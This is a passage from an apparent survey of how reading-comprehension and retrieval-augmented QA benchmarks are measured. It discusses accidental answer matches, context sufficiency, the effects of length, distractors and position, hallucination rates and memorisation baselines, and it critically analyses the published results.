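Guessing can also hide differences between systems. On the full web questions, Clark and Gardner's reader with shared normalisation did about as well as a reader trained on joined paragraphs, but on the verified questions it did clearly better. They suggest that shared normalisation made the reader better at finding clearly stated answers but worse at guessing.

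### Accidental matches in search results

Researchers often use matching words to measure retrievers as well. *QUASAR* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017) defines search accuracy as the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer's words. Reading accuracy is the share of those questions that the reader answers correctly, and overall accuracy is the product of the two. Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen found that retrieving more text raised search accuracy but lowered reading accuracy, and concluded that longer texts are harder to read. Accidental matches could explain part of this, because more text gives the answer's words more chances to appear somewhere irrelevant, and each such match counts as a success for the retriever but usually leads the reader to fail.

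Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi (2021), in *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, checked 20 questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the answer's words. In 30% of cases, the matching passages gave no evidence for the answer. One question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the reference answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. The passage that names him then says that John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups in 1864, so a careful reader might well answer "Newlands" and be marked wrong.

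Accidental matches would raise the earlier estimate that missed retrieval accounted for at least 15 of the 42 points DrQA lost in the full search. If 30% of its retriever's matches were accidental, the figure would be about 32 points. But six cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so missed retrieval could account for anything from about 22 points to the whole fall.

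Asai and colleagues also developed a better test of whether a passage is evidence for an answer. They removed one retrieved passage at a time and had a trained model answer again. If the model failed only when a particular passage was missing, they counted that passage as evidence. They used these cases and human annotations to train a second model to label passages. Training a system to predict these labels while it answered raised its score on Natural Questions from 48.3 to 49.8 EM.

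### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on the reference answer. A context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" here means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where somebody was born. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

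A text can be highly relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that explains what the error means and what causes it is closely related to the question, but it doesn't mention the laboratory, CERN.

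Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which requires the text to support one particular answer given in advance. A text that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but a text can also be sufficient because it supports a different answer. The table applies all three standards to four texts. The reference answer in the last row is a hypothetical one written before 2023, when sesame became the ninth food allergen that US labels must list.

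| Text | Reference answer | Contains the reference's words | Entails the reference | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels killed General Gordon at Khartoum in 1885 | Gordon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Guns of Navarone* is a 1961 war film | The Guns of Navarone | Yes | No | No |
| The creator of *Autumn Leaves* died on August 13, 1896 | 13 August 1896 | No | Yes | Yes |
| US labels must list nine food allergens | Eight | No | No | Yes |

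The definition leaves open how much the reader may add from general knowledge. Joren and colleagues call a text insufficient if the question needs specialised knowledge that the text lacks, but people will disagree about what is specialised. For one TriviaQA question, the reader must name the female member of Eurythmics from a document that lists the duo as Annie Lennox and David A. Stewart. Joshi and colleagues count this as evidence, since most people know which name is a woman's. Banerjee and colleagues ask which character cannot eat brandade, but the only clue in the text is that Stuart is vegan, so the reader has to know that the dish contains fish.

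### Testing the standard

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, without using the reference answers. They deliberately made the set difficult by including texts that were closely related to the question but insufficient. They then compared several automatic methods with the human labels:

- Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93.0% of the labels.
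- A model trained to detect entailment of the reference answer agreed with 82.6%.
- A search for the reference answer's words agreed with 80.9%.

The published precision and recall show that the word search wrongly accepted seven texts that contained the answer's words but were insufficient, and missed 15 that were sufficient but didn't contain the words. Accidental matches were therefore the less common mistake in this test. They made up 13% of all matches, compared with 30% in Asai and colleagues' small sample.

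The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because the human labels follow a definition that doesn't depend on the reference answer. A method that searches for the reference answer will produce different labels whenever the reference is wrong or outdated. However, not needing a reference is also a practical advantage, because a working system can then check its search results before it answers.

Joren and colleagues then had Gemini rate texts from three benchmarks. It judged the text insufficient for 55.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions, each of which combines two to four facts. MuSiQue's makers count all 500 as answerable, and the texts were the 20 short passages that MuSiQue supplies with each question. The share was similar for HotpotQA, which also has many multi-hop questions, but Joren and colleagues had run the search for those texts themselves. It was only 22.6% for FreshQA, where people had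 chosen web pages to support each answer.

### Correct answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues' summary reports that the large models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from their more detailed results. Gemini rated the texts in the first three rows, and people rated those in the last.

| Questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro: sufficient | Gemini 1.5 Pro: insufficient | GPT-4o: sufficient | GPT-4o: insufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: sufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: insufficient |
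|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 89.1 | 41.2 | 89.1 | 44.1 | 73.1 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 83.4 | 49.5 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 74.0 | 40.4 |
| HotpotQA | 67.5 | 49.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Hand-labelled set | 84.1 | 9.6 | 82.5 | 23.1 | 85.7 | 9.6 |

With insufficient text, the models did far worse on the hand-labelled set than on the other three. One possible reason is that the automatic ratings were wrong more often on the benchmarks, and nobody reports checking them by hand on MuSiQue. But rating errors would have to be very common to explain the whole difference. If Gemini answered 83.4% of MuSiQue's questions correctly with sufficient text and only 9.6% with insufficient text, then 54% of the texts rated insufficient would have to be sufficient for it to get 49.5% right in that group. On the hand-labelled set, only four of the 53 texts rated insufficient were actually sufficient.

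Joren and colleagues examined correct answers of this kind and found several other explanations:

- The model could guess, because the question wanted a yes or no or offered two options. One question asks which of two bands has more members.
- The text supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest. One text lists the actresses in a film, and the question asks which role one of them played in a television series.
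- The question was ambiguous and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- The text contained the facts, but combining them required a long series of steps.
- The model knew the answer from its training.

The researchers think that knowledge from training explains most of the cases. It can't explain all of them, because models still answered many questions correctly after the researchers removed the ones that models could answer without any text.

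The models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient. On the hand-labelled set, Gemini gave a wrong answer in 14.3% of these cases, GPT-4o in 12.7% and Claude in 3.2%. Claude abstained in another 11.1%. On HotpotQA, 28% to 33% of the answers were not correct even though Gemini had rated the text sufficient. Better retrieval alone would not have prevented these failures. Some weren't reading errors, however, because the text contradicted the reference answer. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

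Insufficient text may lead a model to more wrong answers than no text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. The second figure covers only the questions whose text was insufficient. Those questions may have been harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

To rule out lucky answers, Banerjee and colleagues make the model cite the lines that support its answer, and they give credit only if both the answer and the cited lines are correct. In their brandade example, the model must answer "Stuart" and cite the line that says he is vegan, so guessing the name is not enough. This method needs a benchmark whose makers have marked the supporting lines.

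### Answers lost on the way to the reader

Even when a retriever finds the right documents, the relevant part may not reach the model, because the documents may be too long for its input or a developer may shorten them to save money. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied this shortening step on HotpotQA. A retriever returned five documents per question, and several selection methods each chose snippets totaling at most 160 tokens, slightly more than the average SQuAD paragraph. Small language models then answered from the snippets.

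The retriever found every gold passage in 7,739 cases, each pairing one question with one selection method. Recall, the usual measure of retrieval, was perfect in all of them because it is the share of gold documents that appear in the search results before any shortening. But the answer's words were missing from the selected text in 27% of these cases. The average EM was 50 when the words were present and 11 when they were missing.

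Across all questions, F1 correlated more strongly with the presence of the answer's words in the selected text (0.50) than with recall (0.31). Recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding word presence raised this to 25.7%.

An obvious objection is that this is nearly circular, because EM rewards a model for producing a certain string, and a model that answers from the text will rarely produce a string that isn't there. Bala replies that word presence is only moderately correlated with recall (0.41) and still predicts scores when recall is perfect. This shows that word presence differs from recall, but it doesn't address the objection that word presence measures nearly the same thing as the score. Word presence and EM also both depend on the answer's wording. If the text paraphrases the reference answer, Bala's measure counts the answer as lost, and EM may give zero to a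 model that correctly copies the paraphrase. Bala acknowledges that a minority of the 27% are paraphrases. Questions with the answer "yes" probably add to the 27% too, since a text can support "yes" without containing the word.

The comparison with recall is also uneven, because Bala measures recall before the text is shortened and word presence afterwards. It would be fairer to compare word presence with the share of gold documents that contribute at least one snippet to the shortened text. That share had a correlation of 0.33 with F1, so word presence is still the better predictor, but by a slightly smaller margin.

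Bala's better evidence comes from changing the text. On another multi-hop dataset, one selection method included more of the gold documents than another but didn't include the answer's words more often, and F1 didn't improve. On HotpotQA, a compression program that deletes individual words removed the answer in an additional 24% of cases, and F1 fell by 12.5 points. But the program also deletes other words that the model may need, so the missing answer may not explain the whole fall. A cleaner experiment would delete the evidence and leave the answer's words in place. If scores stayed high, the models would be picking out a likely string, as the TriviaQA readers sometimes did.

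The finding is still useful to developers. If the retriever finds the right documents but the selection step often drops the answer's words before the model reads them, that step needs fixing, and a simple program can detect this on any test set with reference answers. The 27% figure depends heavily on the 160-token limit. Many current models accept inputs more than a thousand times longer, so developers who use more of that space should lose far fewer answers this way.

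## How do longer texts and competing passages change the score?

If shortening a text removes the answers to some questions, a developer can give the model more of the text. But the model may then fail to use evidence in its input, as Fin-R1 often did in the test on SEC filings.

Most benchmarks change several things at once when they lengthen a text. There is more to read, the evidence is more likely to lie somewhere in the middle, and more passages look relevant without answering the question. Whether the evidence repeats the question's words also matters more, because those words can distinguish it from the rest of the text.

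SQuAD made answers easy to find because its paragraphs were short and its questions often reused their wording, and even the MRQA competition cut passages off after 800 tokens. Researchers have since tried to vary length, position, competing passages and wording separately. They nearly always keep the evidence in the text, so their experiments show how much P(correct | S) depends on what else the text contains.

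### Length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to change only the length. They took short problems, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham between the two. The evidence came first, where models find it most easily, and the question came last. There were four kinds of problem:

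- adding up three numbers from a list of 50
- school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K, with worked steps included in the evidence
- multiple-choice exam questions from a dataset called MMLU
- short programming tasks from a dataset called HumanEval

In a separate run, the models had to copy the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without filler. But its accuracy on these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0% (guessing among the four options would score 25%). Mistral 7B's accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%, although it still copied 99% of them correctly.

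The maths problems are weaker evidence. Llama's copying score fell by 10.1 points on them and its accuracy by 12.3, so failures to find the relevant text could explain most of the drop in accuracy.

Copying evidence on request is easier than finding it unprompted, because the copying prompt names the sections to copy and supplies the first heading of the reply, while the problem-solving prompt does neither. A model that can copy the evidence may still overlook it while answering, so "perfect retrieval" overstates what the copying test shows.

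One possible reason for the fall is that filler dilutes the evidence. A language model represents each token partly through weighted averages of the tokens before it. A softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so each extra token can take weight from the evidence. Suppose the evidence has a raw weight of 1,000 and each filler token has a raw weight of 1. The evidence then gets half the total weight with 1,000 filler tokens, but only about 3% with 30,000.

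Du and colleagues tested this by replacing the essays with spaces, which carry almost no information. They also tried masking the filler, which sets its weight to zero. With masking, the model processes the same words as in the short version, but their position numbers put the question 30,000 tokens after the evidence. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

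| Filler | Sums | Maths | Exam questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Distance and dilution each seem to lower the score on their own. Dilution can't explain the last row because masked tokens have no weight, and in the third row the evidence still comes right before the question, which rules out distance. Du and colleagues link the effect of distance to training, where some positions appear much more often than others.

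The resulting mistakes can be strange. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and the question asks for x3, which is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 is 100, then replied that it couldn't determine x3 without the value of x2.

Added length lowered larger models' scores much less. Du and colleagues tested three closed models, using only spaces as filler. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the maths problems, 3.1 on the programs, 1.0 on the exam questions and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths problems and lost at most 3.9 on any other task.

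The exception was Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so Claude probably often failed to name an option, and the score is a poor measure of its reading. Its published results for the sums and the programs are identical, probably because of a transcription error. The closed models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so there is no copying test for them.

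Du and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the copied text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler or copying.

GPT-4o gained less on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks. On one RULER question-answering task, copying the evidence before answering raised its score from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. This remedy works only if the model copies the evidence accurately. Du and colleagues didn't report RULER results for the two small models, because those models' failures to find the evidence lowered their scores directly.

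Asking models to cite evidence may help in a similar way. When Banerjee and colleagues required models to give the line numbers that supported their answers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models became 9 to 19 points more accurate on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, did not improve.

### Competing passages

Blank spaces are a poor imitation of search results, which a retriever chooses because they resemble the question. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, measured the effect of this resemblance on SQuAD while holding the length fixed. They cut a snippet of 50 words around each answer and compared three conditions:

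1. The model received only this gold snippet.
2. It received the gold snippet and 19 strong distractors, the snippets from other passages that BM25 ranked highest for the question.
3. It received the gold snippet, four strong distractors and 15 weak ones from much further down the ranking.

No distractor contained the words of the answer. The second and third conditions had the same number of snippets and nearly the same number of tokens, about 1,500. The table gives the scores of two small open models.

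| Condition | Phi-2: EM | Phi-2: F1 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: EM | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold snippet alone | 52.5 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 68.3 |
| With 19 strong distractors | 24.5 | 45.9 | 22.0 | 38.7 |
| With 4 strong and 15 weak distractors | 30.5 | 51.6 | 26.5 | 45.5 |

Swapping the 15 distractors restored 6 of the 28 EM points that Phi-2 had lost, or about a fifth. Competition probably accounts for more of the loss than that, because four strong distractors remained. The other 22 points reflect the combined effect of those four distractors, the extra text, and the gold snippet's random position in the list. DrQA's problem of comparing scores between paragraphs can't be the cause, because these models read all the snippets together.

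The estimates of the effect aren't very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in EM runs from 1 to 11 points for Phi-2 and from −0.5 to 9.5 for Qwen. The gains in F1 are clearer for both models. EM also understates the models' performance. With 19 strong distractors, 58% of Qwen's replies contained the correct answer, but only 22% matched it exactly.

The effect also nearly disappeared with longer snippets. With 80-word snippets, replacing strong distractors with weak ones didn't change Qwen's EM and raised its F1 by only 2 points. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets preserve more of the context that shows which passage answers the question.

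The starting score also changed with 80-word snippets. Qwen scored 31.0 EM on the gold snippet alone and 29.5 with 19 strong distractors, a loss of 1.5 points, compared with a loss of 29.5 points with 50-word snippets. A 50-word snippet centred on the answer contains little else to copy, so part of the large drop in the table comes from an unusually easy gold-only condition.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, tested larger models and much longer texts. The questions needed facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers started each text with those articles, then added the articles a retriever ranked highest, up to a total of 128,000 tokens. All twelve models in this test scored lower as the text grew.

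At the longer lengths, distractors from learned search lowered scores more than BM25 distractors did for eleven of the twelve models. The texts were equally long and contained the same evidence, so this result supports Repantis and colleagues' finding. One would also expect it, since articles close to the question in meaning are harder to rule out than articles that merely share its words.

Li and colleagues also reordered the search results to favour articles connected by links to the top results, which raised scores by up to 44%. They attribute the gain to removing harmful distractors, but the models read the articles in ranked order, so the reordering also changed where the evidence appeared. When the researchers shuffled the articles instead, Gemma 3 and one family of Qwen models did worse, and the effect on other models was inconsistent.

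### Position

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the position of the evidence a standard concern. The researchers tested language models on questions about several documents and on looking up values in a long list. Scores were often highest when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input and much lower when it was in the middle, even for models designed for long inputs.

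*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Claude 2.1 found only 27% of the facts that testers had hidden in long texts, and did better when the facts were near the top or bottom. Later models largely overcame this problem on simple lookups. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 found such facts every time, anywhere in a million tokens.

Position can still matter on harder tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed GSM8K maths problems in the middle or at the end of other text and compared accuracy. For the results in the table, that text consisted of similar maths problems, either with or without their solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash belongs to an earlier group of models than the other four. Each percentage comes from 50 problems.

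| Model | 64,000 tokens, solved problems: end | 64,000 tokens, solved problems: middle | 8,000 tokens, unsolved problems: end | 8,000 tokens, unsolved problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |

Adding 64,000 tokens of solved problems barely affected the scores of three of the newer models, but adding 8,000 tokens of unsolved problems lowered their scores by 20 to 36 points. For these models, the kind of surrounding text therefore mattered more than its length.

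This differs somewhat from the problem that Liu and colleagues described, because the whole task moved to the middle, including the question, so the model had to work out which of many problems to solve. In the earlier group of five models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the task was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of an 8,000-token text brought all nine models in the study back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. A reading-comprehension benchmark normally keeps the question in a fixed place and moves only the evidence, so it should produce less of this confusion.

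Position may have little effect in ordinary RAG. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues that found the effect marginal in practical settings. A position that makes the gold passage easier to use also makes a distractor easier to use.

### Wording

In many long-text tests, the evidence is easy to find because it repeats words from the question. *NOLIMA* (2025) avoids this by inserting a sentence into a long text assembled from books and pairing it with a question that shares as few words with that sentence as possible. The brandade question from the previous section follows this design. Its only evidence is that Stuart is vegan, so a search for "brandade" finds nothing.

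*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives the scores of two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering task from RULER. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at four text lengths.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
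| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

When the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 lost more than half its score on NoLiMa but only about a ninth on QA-1. Tested only on a benchmark like QA-1, the model would seem to handle 32,000 tokens quite well.

The two tests differ in wording, but NoLiMa's questions also require an inference and some general knowledge, which may be why both models did badly even at 4,000 tokens. Position also affects the score. A method that changes how the model encodes word positions based on the question raised Qwen 2.5's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 29.1.

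Banerjee and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wording, at least for retrievers. They used the same inserted sentences with two versions of each question. One version mentions fish-based meals, which is fairly close in meaning to being vegan, and the other mentions brandade. The retriever ranked the lines of the text by how close their meaning was to the question's, and the researchers measured how much text it had to return to include the evidence in every case.

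For the indirect questions, the search had to return about a fifth of the text at both lengths (1,900 of 10,000 characters and 202,000 of a million), so it saved relatively little reading. The direct questions required much less text.

### Planted facts and the answer-presence guarantee

NoLiMa is a harder version of the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester plants a sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question about it. This method gives the tester full control over the text's length and the needle's position, and it costs almost nothing.

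*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the planted sentence is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the surrounding text. A model can succeed by looking for the sentence that doesn't belong, and Claude 3 Opus sometimes remarked that the sentence seemed out of place. The evidence is also only as long and complicated as the tester makes it, whereas the evidence in a real book may be spread over several chapters.

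Like SQuAD, planted-fact tests guarantee that the text contains the answer, because the tester puts it there before asking the question. A perfect score at a million tokens shows that the model can find the best match in a very long text, but not what it would do if the tester removed the planted fact.

The strongest models score close to the maximum on simple tests of this kind. Banerjee and colleagues planted two facts among unrelated ones and asked questions that needed both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of them correctly at every text length up to a million characters.

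Models scored much lower when the same researchers tested them on real documents. Each input contained eleven research papers from the same field, and the question identified the relevant paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On the 38 answerable questions, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70, GPT-5.5 0.67, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66, GPT-5 0.61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.59. The models wrongly declined to answer 13–18% of these questions, although the right paper was always in the input.

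These papers are realistic distractors, but the experiment doesn't show how much they lowered the scores. Measuring their effect would require asking the same questions with only the right paper supplied, because experts' questions about research papers are difficult even then. With 38 questions, the differences between the models are also too small to rank them.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting closer to how research assistants work. On 100 questions, each model read a long text, rewrote the query and received new search results, for two or three rounds. The researchers included the necessary articles every time, but scores generally fell as the number of rounds increased, because the models carried early mistakes into later queries. When the models could choose when to stop, none reliably beat its single-round score.

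### Invented answers in long texts

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, varies the length of the text and does not guarantee that it contains an answer. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, uses templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts. Because the database determines exactly what the documents contain, a program can write questions that the documents are certain not to answer. Some ask about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others ask for a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answers anyway.

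Roig tested 35 open models, most of them at several lengths. The table gives each model's fabrication rate at the temperature that minimised it. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) The last row is the average for the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths.

| Model | 32,000 tokens (%) | 128,000 tokens (%) | 200,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Not tested |
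| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Average of eleven models | 24 | 27 | 39 |

Roig's summary emphasises the best rate at each length, which rises from 1.2% to 3.2% and then to more than 10%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because GLM 4.5, the best model at the first two lengths, wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next, the best model at that length, started at 7.0% and rose by only about 3 points.

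Among the eleven models with complete results, the average rate of invented answers hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most of the increase came at 200,000, and GLM 4.6 contributed a large part of it. Although that model supports texts of 200,000 tokens, it went from inventing answers to one in seven of these questions to more than two-thirds.

The longer texts also contained more documents made from the same templates, so the number of similar records increased with length. Unlike the work by Repantis and colleagues, the study therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar records. It also didn't include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

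Roig's results at a single length show more directly what a benchmark misses when it guarantees that the text answers every question. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5% of the questions whose answer was in one document, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. With the guarantee, their scores would be nearly the same. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the questions without an answer, while Llama invented answers to 49.5%. If a fifth of all questions had no answer, SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule would give GLM 4.5 Air about 92 and Llama about 82.

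## How much of the score could be earned without the passage?

Roig's documents contain only invented facts, so a model has to read them to answer the questions reliably. Most benchmarks use real texts about real subjects, so a model may be able to answer some of the questions without reading. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) measured how often this happened on five benchmarks by training models on versions of each in which either the passage or the question was useless.

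For the question-only version, the researchers replaced the passage with random words. If the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among those words. For the passage-only version, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer.

In three of the benchmarks, the model fills in a word missing from a sentence. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), it reads 20 sentences from a children's book and picks which of ten candidate words is missing from the 21st. In Who-did-What, it picks the person's name missing from a news sentence, using another article about the same events. In the CNN dataset, it picks the name missing from a summary sentence. Neutral labels replace all the names in that dataset, so the model can't use what it has learned about particular people.

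The table gives accuracy in percent, or F1 for SQuAD.

| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, missing common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On CBT, a model given only the question earned at least two-thirds of the full score. On three of CBT's four kinds of missing word, a second type of model did about as well when it read only the last of the passage's 20 sentences as when it read all 20.

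The fifth benchmark, bAbI, has 20 tasks with short texts that a program generates from templates. On one task, the model was right 93% of the time with both the question and the passage, and 91% with the question alone. On four others, it scored above 80% with the passage alone.

SQuAD did best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it "unusually carefully-designed". They credit the span format, which requires a model to point to a place in the passage, whereas a CBT model can pick the most plausible of ten words without reading the story.

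However, these baselines detect only shortcuts that ignore the question or the passage completely, and SQuAD's best-known shortcuts use a little of both. A model that looks for words from the question, or returns the only year in the paragraph, would do poorly if either the question or the passage were removed, but could still do well on SQuAD.

The question-only score of 4.0 also reflects the limits of 2018 models. The right answer was still among the scattered candidates, but the model had learned almost entirely from SQuAD's own training questions, so it had little outside knowledge for picking it out.

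### Answers from memory

A language model can generate any text as its answer, and its training data usually includes Wikipedia, the source of the passages in SQuAD and Natural Questions. It may therefore have learned the answer before it is given the passage, so a correct answer no longer shows that it read the passage. Memorization probably explains most of the correct answers that Joren and colleagues observed when the text was insufficient, and it causes the same problem in tests of web-search agents. The usual check is the no-passage score, the model's score on the questions without any text.

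*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports how four open models scored without a passage and with the gold passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The MS MARCO questions come from the logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

| Model | Natural Questions: no passage | Natural Questions: gold | TriviaQA: no passage | TriviaQA: gold | MS MARCO: no passage | MS MARCO: gold |
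|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 19.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 59.2 | 88.0 | 17.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 20.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34.5 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 91.4 | 20.8 | 70.7 |

Llama answered three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions from memory. That doesn't mean memory accounts for three-quarters of its score with the passage, because it could probably have found many of the same answers by reading. Suppose a model finds the answer in the text with probability r, independently knows it with probability m, and is right if either happens. Then

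P(correct) = r + (1 − r) × m

and memory adds only (1 − r) × m to what reading alone would earn. If m is 0.6, memory adds 3 points to the score of a model that finds 95% of the answers in the text, but 30 points if it finds only half of them. Memory therefore distorts a score most when the reading is difficult or the retriever often misses the passage.

Solving the formula for r gives (P(correct) − m) / (1 − m). On TriviaQA, r is 62% for Llama and 71% for Qwen3 8B, although Llama has the higher score with the gold passage. The order also reverses on Natural Questions, where r is 54% for Llama and 57% for Qwen3 8B. But the independence assumption is doubtful, because questions that a model can't answer from memory are probably harder to answer from the text too, and Llama has fewer easy ones left.

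No-passage scores tend to rise as models improve. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a benchmark designed in 2021 so that models could not answer its questions without the text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% F1 on it with no documents.

The score without the passage also depends on what the questions ask for. On one task in *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, average accuracy was 73% with the document and 31% without it. Without the document, a model could still give the widely known target year for malaria goals, 2030. But when asked how many obstacles the document mentioned, it answered "many" instead of two.

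### Questions about fresh news

One remedy is to ask about events that happened after the model's training. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this by collecting the previous day's news articles and having GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them and discard unclear ones. A day's set of about 2,000 questions costs around $4, so anyone can make a new set when the old one is out of date.

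GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that nobody could answer without the article. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2,350 questions in the set from 22 March 2025. In the open version, the tested model had to produce the answer itself, in the article's exact words.

| Model | Four options: no article | Four options: with article | Open: no article | Open: with article |
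|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 96.6 | 17.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2 | 96.5 | 17.8 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 95.7 | 16.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.0 | 96.2 | 17.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 59.1 | 4.6 | 70.1 |

GPT-4o chose the right option for 60% of the questions without seeing the news. If it knew the 17.7% it got right in the open version and guessed blindly among the four options on the rest, it would score about 38%. The other 22 points probably come mostly from ruling out implausible options. For example, one question asks when the boxer George Foreman was born, and two of the four dates are in 2009 and 2011. The open version also understates what GPT-4o knew, because its strict matching gives no credit for a correct answer that is worded differently.

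Some of the questions are about older facts or events. News articles repeat background facts, such as the year Pope Francis lost part of a lung, and many stories run for months. When people checked 200 questions from another day, they judged 92% clear but only 66% both clear and fresh. They often disagreed about freshness, so the second figure is rough.

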